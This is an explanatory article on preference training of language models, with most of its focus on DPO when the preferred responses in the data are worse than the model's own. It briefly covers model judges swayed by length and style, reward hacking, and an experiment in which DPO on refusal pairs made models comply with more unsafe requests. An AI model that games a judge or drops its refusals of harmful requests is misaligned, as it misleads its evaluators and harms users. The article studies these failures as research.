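# Preference training when the model already outperforms the preferred responses

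## How does a model learn from pairs of responses?

Preference training improves a language model using comparisons between responses. Developers collect two responses to a prompt, have a person or another model mark the better one, and adjust the language model to favour that response over the other. This is part of post-training, which turns a model that has only learned to continue text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. A comparison ranks the two responses without establishing whether either is good, so the preferred response can still be worse than what the model in training would have written itself. In that case, the effect on the model depends on how it learns from pairs.

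### Policies and imitation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt $x$ and the text it has written so far. The probability of a whole response $y$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the text so far as a state and the next token as an action.

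The probability of a whole response is very small, so the arithmetic uses logarithms. If a response has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of about 0.3, the log-probability of the response is roughly −120. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt must sum to one. Training that makes some responses more likely therefore makes others less likely, which can include responses nobody has looked at.

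The simplest kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with responses they consider good and raise the log-probability the model assigns to each response, token by token. This trains the model to imitate the examples, and ideally it would end up writing just like them. If the examples are worse than the model's own work, successful imitation makes the model worse.

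### Two routes from comparisons to a better policy

Good examples are expensive to write, and people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an expert one. Models can therefore be trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The classic method for using such pairs comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). First, a team of 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked outputs of the resulting models on 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses. Finally, the model being trained, called the policy, wrote responses to 31,000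 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the policy towards higher scores. Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

To get scores out of comparisons, the reward model needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, on which the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

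$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model until the preferences in the data are as probable as possible. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so a reward model that gives a pair 8 and 6 fits the comparison exactly as well as one that gives 3 and 1.

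Reinforcement learning against a reward model is still in use, though often with a different algorithm. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is now common. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the reward model scores each. The update then makes the relatively high-scoring responses more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The policy learns from text it has just written, and the comparisons affect it only through the reward model's scores.

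The other route, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a single loss on the pairs can replace both reward modelling and reinforcement learning. The policy doesn't have to generate new text during training, and DPO made preference training practical for groups that had struggled to get reinforcement learning to work. In the original experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO.

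DPO has not displaced reinforcement learning, and many developers use both. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, describes a long stage of learning from a teacher model, then a short DPO run, then reinforcement learning interleaved with more SFT. *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical components of modern post-training. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert says that DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that laboratories with enough engineers mostly get higher peak performance by other means.

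### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same goal as the reinforcement learning route, which is to earn high reward without straying far from the starting point. The starting point is the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. The goal reads

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

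The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy, and it is zero only when the two models give every response the same probability. Without the penalty, the policy could drift into odd text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

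This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the KL term and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the goal into minimising the average of $\log \pi - \log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}\big)$. That would be a KL divergence between the policy and the reweighted reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, except that the latter does not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum over all responses, $Z(x)$, repairs this, and since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, the repair does not move the minimum. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

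$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the ideal policy takes the reference model and multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible text. The trick is to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

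The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, and it cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a preference that contains nothing but the policy and the reference model. Put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the ideal one, write $y_c$ and $y_r$ for the chosen and rejected responses, and take the negative logarithm. With the prompt left out of the notation, since it is the same throughout, the loss is

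$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r)\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The implicit reward $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between a response's current probability and its probability under the reference model. It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every response some probability, any reward function can be written in this form, up to a constant for each prompt. That constant affects neither the preferences nor the best policy.

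### One pair in numbers

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110. At the start, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, or 0.693. After some training, the policy's log-probabilities are −115 and −125, up 5 for the chosen response and down 15 for the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original experiments, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −1.5. The gap is 2, and the loss has fallen to $-\log \sigma(2)$, or 0.127.

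The parameter $\beta$ determines how much the log-probabilities must shift to produce a given gap in implicit reward. A gap of 2 takes a relative shift of 20 in log-probability when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only 4 when $\beta$ is 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summaries. With a larger $\beta$, the loss becomes small after a smaller shift, so the policy stays closer to the reference model.

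The pair also loses influence as the gap widens. Each update is weighted by $\sigma$ of the difference between the two implicit rewards, rejected minus chosen. In this example the weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 by the time the gap is 2. It would be 0.88 for a pair that the policy ranked wrongly by the same margin. This weighting matters because a cruder baseline without it, which raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, produced summaries that broke down into repetitions of the word "when".

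The update formula has one part that raises the chosen response and one that lowers the rejected response, and it is tempting to conclude that this is what happens. The loss does not require it. Only the gap enters the formula, and D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out that three quite different movements can widen it. Starting from the pair above:

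| Movement | Change in log-probability, chosen | Change in log-probability, rejected | Implicit rewards | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen up, rejected down | +5 | −15 | 0.5 and −1.5 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Both up | +25 | +5 | 2.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Both down | −10 | −30 | −1.0 and −3.0 | 2 | 0.127 |

These models have the same loss but are very different. In the top row, the chosen response has become about 150 times more likely than it was. In the bottom row, it has become about 22,000 times less likely, an outcome known as likelihood displacement. In principle, comparisons among all possible responses would leave only one policy that fits, because probabilities must sum to one. With only two responses per prompt, many policies fit the data equally well.

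### A model that writes at 9

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe a hypothetical dataset in which the chosen responses tend to score 8 out of 10 for quality and the rejected ones 6, while the model being trained already writes at 9. Every label is correct, since 8 beats 6. Yet if training makes the chosen responses more likely, it may shift the model from its own better answers towards worse ones. They propose an anchored objective, a loss that also specifies whether each response's probability should rise or fall.

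One might naturally expect, then, that such training pulls the model towards 8. More generally, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen responses fundamentally limits DPO, and that it is unreasonable to expect the trained model's responses to be much better than the chosen ones. On this account, the rejected responses matter less, and a wide contrast within pairs helps mostly because such pairs tend to have better chosen responses.

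The opposite view is that the model learns what makes an 8 better than a 6 and moves further in that direction. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) defend this view in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* against what they describe as the common wisdom that strong models need strong data. Suppose the better response in each pair is the one that checks its arithmetic and answers the user's question. A model that learns to do both more often can improve from 9, even though no response in the data is as good as its own.

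Taken literally, the derivation of DPO supports the optimistic expectation. The ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, so if reward tracks quality, a response worth 9 gains probability relative to one worth 8, and the 8 gains relative to a 6. Nothing in the formula lowers the model to the quality of its data. But the formula assumes that the reward is accurate for every response, including the model's own, while the loss compares only the two responses in each pair. The two expectations differ on how training on the 8 and the 6 affects the 9, which is not in the data, and the mathematics so far does not settle this. The same uncertainty is easier to see in a reward model, which learns from 8s and 6s but must then score new 9s.

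One early result suggests that the chosen responses don't strictly limit how good the model can become. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the chosen responses in a public set of dialogues from Anthropic, then applied DPO with the same pairs. GPT-4 rated the final model's answers above the chosen responses. But Pythia had first learned to imitate those responses and started DPO at or below their level, so the result is weak evidence about a model that starts above it.

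### Where the responses come from

Whether a model that writes at 9 is trained on a pair scoring 8 and 6 depends on who wrote the pair. On-policy data consists of responses that the current policy has just written. Off-policy data consists of responses by people, other models, or older versions of the same model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compare both kinds. For on-policy pairs, the model to be trained answers each prompt twice and a judge picks the winner. For off-policy pairs, two other models write the answers. Two responses from a model that writes at 9 will score around 9, and a competent judge will on average choose the better one. Off-policy pairs come with no such guarantee, because whoever wrote them may be much stronger or much weaker than the policy.

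A preference dataset is offline if developers fix it before training and do not refresh it as the policy changes. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this from whether the data is off-policy, which depends on who produced the responses. In the original outline of DPO, the data is offline but starts out on-policy. The reference model writes both responses for every prompt, people label them, and training then runs on the stored result. The data is on-policy at the first update, because the policy and the reference model are still identical, and becomes steadily less so as the policy changes. Ouyang and colleagues describe how to refresh the data by collecting new comparisons on the best current policy, training a new reward model and repeating the process.

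In practice people reuse datasets, as Rafailov and colleagues acknowledged. Their summary comparisons used samples from a different model that others had trained in a similar way, and the responses in the Anthropic dialogues came from a large model whose identity they did not know. When the model that wrote the responses was unavailable, they first fine-tuned their own model on the chosen responses so that the reference model would resemble the source of the data. This step makes sense for a weak model, but it teaches a model that already writes better than the dataset to imitate worse responses before preference training begins.

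## When are the preferred responses worse than the model's own?

Preference datasets are expensive to build, so developers keep using them long after better models have replaced the ones that wrote the responses. The quality of the chosen responses is fixed at collection, while each new policy starts from a higher level. How far a dataset lags behind the policy depends mainly on who wrote its responses.

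### Who wrote the responses, and who ranked them

In some datasets, people wrote the responses. TL;DR (2020) matches Reddit posts with human summaries, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a filtered version with 123,169 posts. FLORES-200 (2022) contains human translations of the same sentences into about 200 languages. TL;DR and FLORES-200 both give one response per prompt, which suits SFT, but a developer who wants preference pairs needs a second response to compare with the human one. Stanford Human Preferences (2022) already has pairs, each made up of two replies to the same Reddit post.

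In other datasets, older models wrote the responses and people ranked them. The best-known are OpenAI's comparisons of summaries (2020; 92,858 pairs), its WebGPT comparisons of answers to questions (2021; 19,578 pairs) and Anthropic's Helpful dialogues (2022; 118,263 pairs). These come from the period of GPT-3 and its first successors. The human rankings may still be sound, but few developers would now accept responses like these from a new model.

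A model can also do the ranking. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the UltraFeedback dataset this way because human feedback was slow and costly to collect. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public collections and, for each prompt, drew four models at random from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Bard, through Llama 2 chat models of three sizes, to weak open models such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. GPT-4 then read the four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A popular version called UltraFeedback Binarized turns the scores into about 61,000 training pairs. It uses the highest-scored response as the chosen one and picks the rejected one at random from the other three.

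D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared this dataset with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a slightly newer model that Meta released in 2024. About 80% of the chosen responses came from models that ranked below it on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. This is unsurprising given how Cui and colleagues built the dataset. If each of the 17 models had an equal chance of being among the four drawn for a prompt, GPT-4 answered only 24% of the prompts, and 42% had no answer from any of the three commercial models. For those 42%, the best available response came from an open model of 2023, however well GPT-4 ranked the four.

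However, the 80% figure compares models rather than the individual responses used in training. A chosen response is the best of four, so it can beat a typical answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct even if the model that wrote it ranks lower. The share of chosen responses that are worse than Llama's own may well be below 80%. This distinction hardly matters for a current model, because all 17 models are now more than three years old.

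A dataset of weak responses can still be useful. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sorted the models behind UltraFeedback into strong, middle and weak groups, built a subset of 10,000 prompts from each, and found little difference in overall performance after training. The paper concluded that GPT-4's choices between responses mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote them. But the experiment didn't compare the subsets with the model being trained, so it doesn't show what happens when that model starts out stronger than all three groups.

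### Human translations against model translations

Human-written data might seem safer, since models fell short of human work for a long time. Translation is a good place to check this, because researchers have graded human and machine translations side by side for years.

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, compared the human translations in FLORES-200 with translations by GPT-4 and by ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model built on Llama 2. They used 2,009 sentences in each direction between English and each of German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. They scored the translations with two metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET. Both are models with about 10 billion parameters that estimate quality from the source and the translation, without a reference translation, so resembling the human translation does not raise a score. The percentages below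 are the share of sentences for which the model's translation scored higher than the human one.

| Direction | Translator | KIWI-XXL | Above human | XCOMET | Above human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | Human | 85.31 | | 88.82 | |
| Into English | ALMA | 88.33 | 73% | 92.68 | 60% |
| Into English | GPT-4 | 89.21 | 79% | 94.66 | 54% |
| Out of English | Human | 87.85 | | 94.42 | |
| Out of English | ALMA | 85.62 | 42% | 93.07 | 35% |
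| Out of English | GPT-4 | 87.30 | 49% | 94.21 | 38% |

Both models scored clearly above the human translations when translating into English. Out of English, the human translations scored slightly higher on average, though the models still did better on a large minority of sentences. So even for one policy and one dataset, whether the human response is worse depends on the translation direction and the individual sentence.

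Xu and colleagues found that ALMA's translations into English scored higher than the human translations it had learned to imitate, including some from FLORES-200. This fits poorly with a strict version of their claim that SFT caps a model at the quality of its training data.

For each sentence in their training data, Xu and colleagues compared the human translation with GPT-4's and ALMA's own instead of treating it as the target. They scored each candidate by averaging the two metrics, then used the highest-scoring one as the chosen response and the lowest as the rejected one, and dropped the third. Human translations make up between 17% (German) and 27% (Czech) of the resulting data. Since ALMA's own translation was always a candidate, the chosen response could never score below it, so it was never worse than the model's own as long as the metrics are right.

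They then trained ALMA on these pairs, plus a small set of human-labelled ones that made little difference. Their loss, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_c) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_r)\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_c)$$

The left-hand term is the DPO loss without the reference model, which saves memory and time. The right-hand term is the SFT loss on the chosen response. On separate test sets, CPO raised the average KIWI-XXL score for translation out of English from 82.66 to 85.74, above the 83.47 of the human references for those sets. DPO on the same pairs scored 82.07 and SFT on the chosen responses scored 82.42, both slightly below the starting point. The differences were smaller for translation into English, where CPO raised the score from 81.50 to 82.43 and SFT reached 81.99.

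The SFT run trained the model to imitate the chosen translations, most of which were not human, so it doesn't show what further imitation of the human references would have done. The closest comparison is ALMA itself, which was trained earlier on human translations. Adding the SFT term to ordinary DPO also brought notable gains, which suggests that DPO's poor result came at least as much from the loss as from the data.

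Xu and colleagues used the same metrics to choose the training data and to grade the result, so higher scores might only mean that the translations suited the metrics better. When they retrained using only one of the two metrics to choose the pairs, scores on the other rose by nearly as much. They also had four bilingual raters score English translations of 400 Chinese sentences without knowing which version of ALMA had produced each one. The average rose from 4.86 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 6. This is decent evidence that training improved ALMA. But the raters never saw the human references, so the finding that models outscored people is based only on the metrics.

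Human graders have since made that comparison at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where experts mark errors in the competing systems' translations and, for most language pairs, in the human reference too. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reviews these annotations for 2022 to 2024. In the first two years, the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, it ranked first in none of three. It came second of 15 for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish, while the two references for English to German came sixth and ninth of 19.

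Similarly, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human references reached the winning group in only six of 15 language pairs, on texts that the organisers had selected to be difficult. But a reference that ranks eighth of 15 entries still beats seven systems, and it would be a good training target for those seven even though it would be a poor one for the best systems.

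Human references also vary widely in quality. Kim and colleagues found at least one marked error in 19% of segments for English to Spanish and in 87% for Chinese to English in 2023, where the reference ranked 12th of 16. The share of flawed segments doesn't determine the ranking by itself, because the 2022 English to Chinese reference had errors in 86% of its segments and still ranked first.

There is less evidence outside translation. In the original DPO experiments, summaries from a DPO-trained model beat the human-written summaries in TL;DR, but those experiments date from 2023 and used a model far weaker than today's. For general instruction-following, the 80% figure for UltraFeedback also suggests that preferred responses can be worse than the model's own, though the preferred responses there were written by older models, not people.

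### Worse in which respect?

All of these comparisons reduce quality to a single score or ranking. A more exact definition comes from Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, who work on translation at Amazon. Let $y_b$ be the response the policy would write itself, and let $Q_k$ measure quality in one respect, such as accuracy, fluency or house style. On their definition, a dataset is stale if on a fair share of prompts

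$$Q_k(x, y_c) > Q_k(x, y_b) \;\text{ for } k \in S, \qquad Q_k(x, y_c) < Q_k(x, y_b) \;\text{ for all other } k,$$

where $S$ is a small set of respects in which the chosen response is still ahead. Such a response is worse overall but worth learning from in part.

Dhaipule and colleagues use post-edits, which are human corrections of machine translations, in this case from an older system that Amazon has since replaced. Post-editors fix what is wrong and leave the rest, so the old system's phrasing remains. The researchers measured this on 24,220 English to Hindi segments by counting the edits needed to turn one text into another, relative to length. The post-edits were closer to the old system's output (0.43) than to the new model's (0.52). But many post-edits replace formal, Sanskrit-derived vocabulary with the everyday words that the company's style guide calls for, which the new model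 often failed to use. Dhaipule and colleagues say that the post-edits are worse than the new model's translations in most other respects, but they give no direct comparison, and closeness to an old system's wording does not prove low quality.

A chosen response can also be less well written than the model's own but show better behavior. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to obtain a prescription drug without a prescription. The chosen response, written by an old model, declines in two clumsy sentences and suggests seeing a doctor. The new model gives fluent, complete and accurate instructions. A judge who looks at writing or knowledge will prefer the new response, while a developer who wants the model to decline should prefer the old one. The new model would improve by learning to decline as the old response does, but would get worse if it also learned to write like it.

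The policy can have a high average win rate against the preferred responses and still be worse on some prompts. Suppose it wins 80% of comparisons on ordinary requests, which make up 90% of the prompts, and 20% on requests it should refuse. Its overall win rate is 74%, which seems to justify discarding the data even though the preferred responses are better on the requests where a mistake may do the most harm.

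Averaging scores across qualities has a similar effect. When Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback, they averaged GPT-4's scores for four qualities. A response with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2 then beats one with 4 on everything, even if the 2 is for truthfulness. Ranking by one quality alone isn't safer. In *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*, Wu, Nagata and colleagues (2024) chose among translations by ChatGPT, DeepL and people, using only the share of source words that had a counterpart in the translation. Most of the chosen translations came from ChatGPT, and a large share of the human ones were rejected. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of quality problems in human translation. It may partly reflect the measure, since good translators often rephrase a sentence in ways that leave individual words without a counterpart.

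### Testing a dataset before training

A developer can test with fairly little effort how a policy's answers compare with a dataset's chosen responses. The policy answers a sample of the dataset's prompts, using the settings intended for real use, and a judge compares each answer with the chosen response. The judge should not know which is which, and the order should be random. The developer should break down the policy's win rate by domain and, where it matters, by quality. UltraFeedback is easy to divide because its prompts come from six collections with different purposes. The developer should group prompts that call for a refusal separately and tell the judge what the developer's refusal policy requires for them.

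Each group needs enough comparisons to give a useful estimate of its win rate. For a win rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points with 200 comparisons and about 3 with 1,000. An overall sample of 1,000 can therefore give a reliable average while the estimate for a domain with only 40 prompts remains very uncertain.

Win rates that include ties also need careful reading. In the human evaluation by Xu and colleagues, the trained model had a win rate of 78% and the original model 63%. These add up to more than 100% because a tie counted as a win for both. Ties made up 40% of the comparisons. The trained model won 38% outright and the original 22%, which is a less dramatic but more informative comparison.

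Comparing the policy's responses with the rejected ones is also useful. If the policy's response is better than the rejected response but worse than the chosen one, the chosen response is still worth training toward. If it is better than both, only the difference between them can help. Two datasets, or two domains within one dataset, can have the same win rate against chosen responses but differ in how the policy compares with the rejected ones.

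Once the policy is better than the chosen responses, scoring it by how closely it matches them can be misleading. When Dhaipule and colleagues trained their model to imitate the post-edits, its score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text, rose by 8.4 points, but the share of translations that passed all seven of their quality checks rose by only 1.8 percentage points. Their best method raised that share by 14.9 points and had the lowest BLEU score of all. Kim and colleagues saw a related effect in English to German translations with chrF, another overlap measure. The correlation between chrF and human judgement was weakly positive (0.14) where the reference was free of errors and negative (−0.16) where the reference was flawed.

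### Length and style bias in model judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so another model usually makes these comparisons. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that pairs ranked by a model judge can be biased towards longer answers. This matters a great deal with old data, because old responses are often short. Cui and colleagues report an average response length of 305 tokens in UltraFeedback, but only 95 in Anthropic's Helpful dialogues and 37 in OpenAI's summaries. A current model that answers in 400 tokens may beat a 95-token response partly because its answer is longer, and the data will then look more outdated than it is.

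Headings, bullet points and a confident tone can also sway a judge without making an answer more correct, and they can reveal which response is newer, so the comparison is no longer really blind. Cui and colleagues tried to limit this bias in UltraFeedback by drawing on models of different sizes from the same family. Responses in a similar style then appear at several levels of quality, so style predicts the score poorly. When testing old data against a new policy, a developer can strip the formatting from both responses and report the win rate separately for pairs of similar length. If the policy's lead disappears in those pairs, much of it was probably due to verbosity.

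A judge may also favour text from its own family of models, which is a risk in UltraFeedback because GPT-4 scored responses that GPT-4 had written. Dhaipule and colleagues reduced this risk by using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade a model from OpenAI. Automatic translation metrics can fail in a similar way when systems use them to pick their own outputs. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour systems that generate several translations and keep the one a quality metric scores highest. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which led that ranking in all but one language pair, did considerably worse when people graded the translations.

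Having people grade a sample is therefore a useful check, provided they grade each quality separately. Professional translators graded 2,000 of Dhaipule and colleagues' English to Hindi segments. By their grades, training raised the share passing every check by 13.8 percentage points, close to the 14.9 points measured by the model judge on a larger test set. But for fluency alone, the translators' grades showed a gain of 37.3 points, compared with only 16.5 from the model judge. People can still evaluate this model with some confidence, but that gets harder as models become more capable than their judges.

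## Why does the preferred response often become less likely?

The DPO loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely, and this happens often in practice. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this likelihood displacement and defined it as a decrease in the average log-probability of the chosen responses over training that lowers the loss.

If both members of a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse. When the chosen response is worse than the model's usual output, the responses that gain probability may also be better than the chosen one. A developer therefore can't tell from the chosen response's falling log-probability whether training is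 going well, because that depends on which responses replace it.

### Displacement with a single prompt

Earlier researchers attributed displacement to complications such as limited model capacity, long responses or interference between training examples. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer with one token to say whether it agreed. They briefly fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

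| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
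| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The size of the drop in the preferred response's probability is a poor predictor of harm. The largest drop, from 0.99 to 0.03, was benign because Llama-3-8B shifted probability from "Yes" to the same word with different capitalization or a leading space. The catastrophic cases occurred when the preferred and rejected responses had similar meanings. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes". Razin and colleagues found similar results without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss.

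### Why an unrelated token can gain

Before it writes a token, a language model condenses the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, $h$. Every token $v$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $W_v$ of the same length. The inner product $W_v \cdot h$ is the token's logit, and the model turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(v) = \frac{e^{W_v \cdot h}}{\sum_u e^{W_u \cdot h}}$$

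When the responses are single tokens, $c$ and $r$, the sum in the denominator is the same for both and cancels from the difference in log-probability:

$$\log \pi(c) - \log \pi(r) = (W_c - W_r) \cdot h$$

DPO is designed to increase this difference. The most direct way to do this through the hidden state is to move it along $W_c - W_r$. A step of size $\eta$ changes the logit of every token $v$ by $\eta\, W_v \cdot (W_c - W_r)$, whether or not the token was in the pair. Any token whose output vector points in roughly the same direction as $W_c - W_r$ gets a higher logit.

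A model with three tokens and two-dimensional vectors is enough to show the effect. Suppose "No" is the chosen token and "Never" the rejected one. The difference between their output vectors is (0.5, 0.5).

| Token | Output vector | Logit change per unit step | Probability at start | After step of size 1 | After step of size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0.5) | −0.25 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
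| Never | (−1.5, 0) | −0.75 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Yes | (1, 0.5) | +0.75 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.76 |

The first coordinate roughly represents whether the answer is positive or negative. "No" and "Never" are both negative, but "Never" is more so, so subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives a vector that points towards "Yes". Training reduces the loss from 0.693 to 0.598 (with $\beta = 0.1$) and raises "No" from 8.5 times as likely as "Never" to 63 times as likely, but the model now mostly answers "Yes".

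A token loses probability when the change in its logit is less than the average change over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. At the start this average is −0.25, the same as the change for "No", so a tiny step leaves "No" at 0.85. As "Yes" becomes more likely, the average rises and the probability of "No" begins to fall, which is why the larger step lowers it so much more.

The same three tokens can also produce benign displacement. When "No" is the chosen token and "Yes" the rejected one, the difference is (−2, 0). A step of size 1 lowers "No" from 0.85 to 0.76, but "Never" rises from 0.10 to 0.24 and "Yes" almost disappears. "No" loses more probability than it did in the first step in the table, but the model is now more likely to give a negative answer.

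This example keeps the output vectors fixed, but real training changes them too. Razin and colleagues account for this and still find that displacement is worse when the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens are more alike, and that other tokens gain probability according to how well their output vectors align with the difference between those two.

### Predicting displacement with the CHES score

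A longer response has a hidden state at every position, which makes the analysis harder. Razin and colleagues simplify it by treating each hidden state as a quantity that training can adjust freely. On this assumption, overlap between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses mostly pushes the chosen response down, while overlap among the chosen response's own hidden states mostly pushes it up. They turn this into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

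$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

Here $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the hidden states over all positions in the chosen and rejected responses. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly, so the pair should cause more displacement.

To test this, they scored every pair in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset. They then picked 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each subset separately. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher CHES scores always had more displacement, for all three models in the table above. The chosen responses lost the most probability in the highest-scoring subset and gained probability in the lowest-scoring one.

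Two simpler measures did not predict displacement: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the similarity of their final hidden states alone. So two responses can be worded quite differently and still cause displacement if the model represents them similarly. The score depends on the model as well as the pair, so a developer who reuses an old dataset has to compute it again for each new policy.

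The score has a length bias. Hidden states from different responses almost always have a positive inner product (over 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a long rejected response raises the score by adding more terms. When filtering data, Razin and colleagues use a version of the score that adjusts for length.

### Training on refusals that made models comply

Displacement is hard to judge in ordinary conversation because many responses could gain probability and some may be good. Razin and colleagues therefore used unsafe requests, where refusals are easy to tell from harmful answers. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, which already refused most such requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and a refusal was always preferred to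 a non-refusal. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

DPO on these pairs made the models refuse less often, when it should have made them refuse more. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts. Safety training often makes models refuse more and help somewhat less, but here nothing in the data rewarded greater helpfulness.

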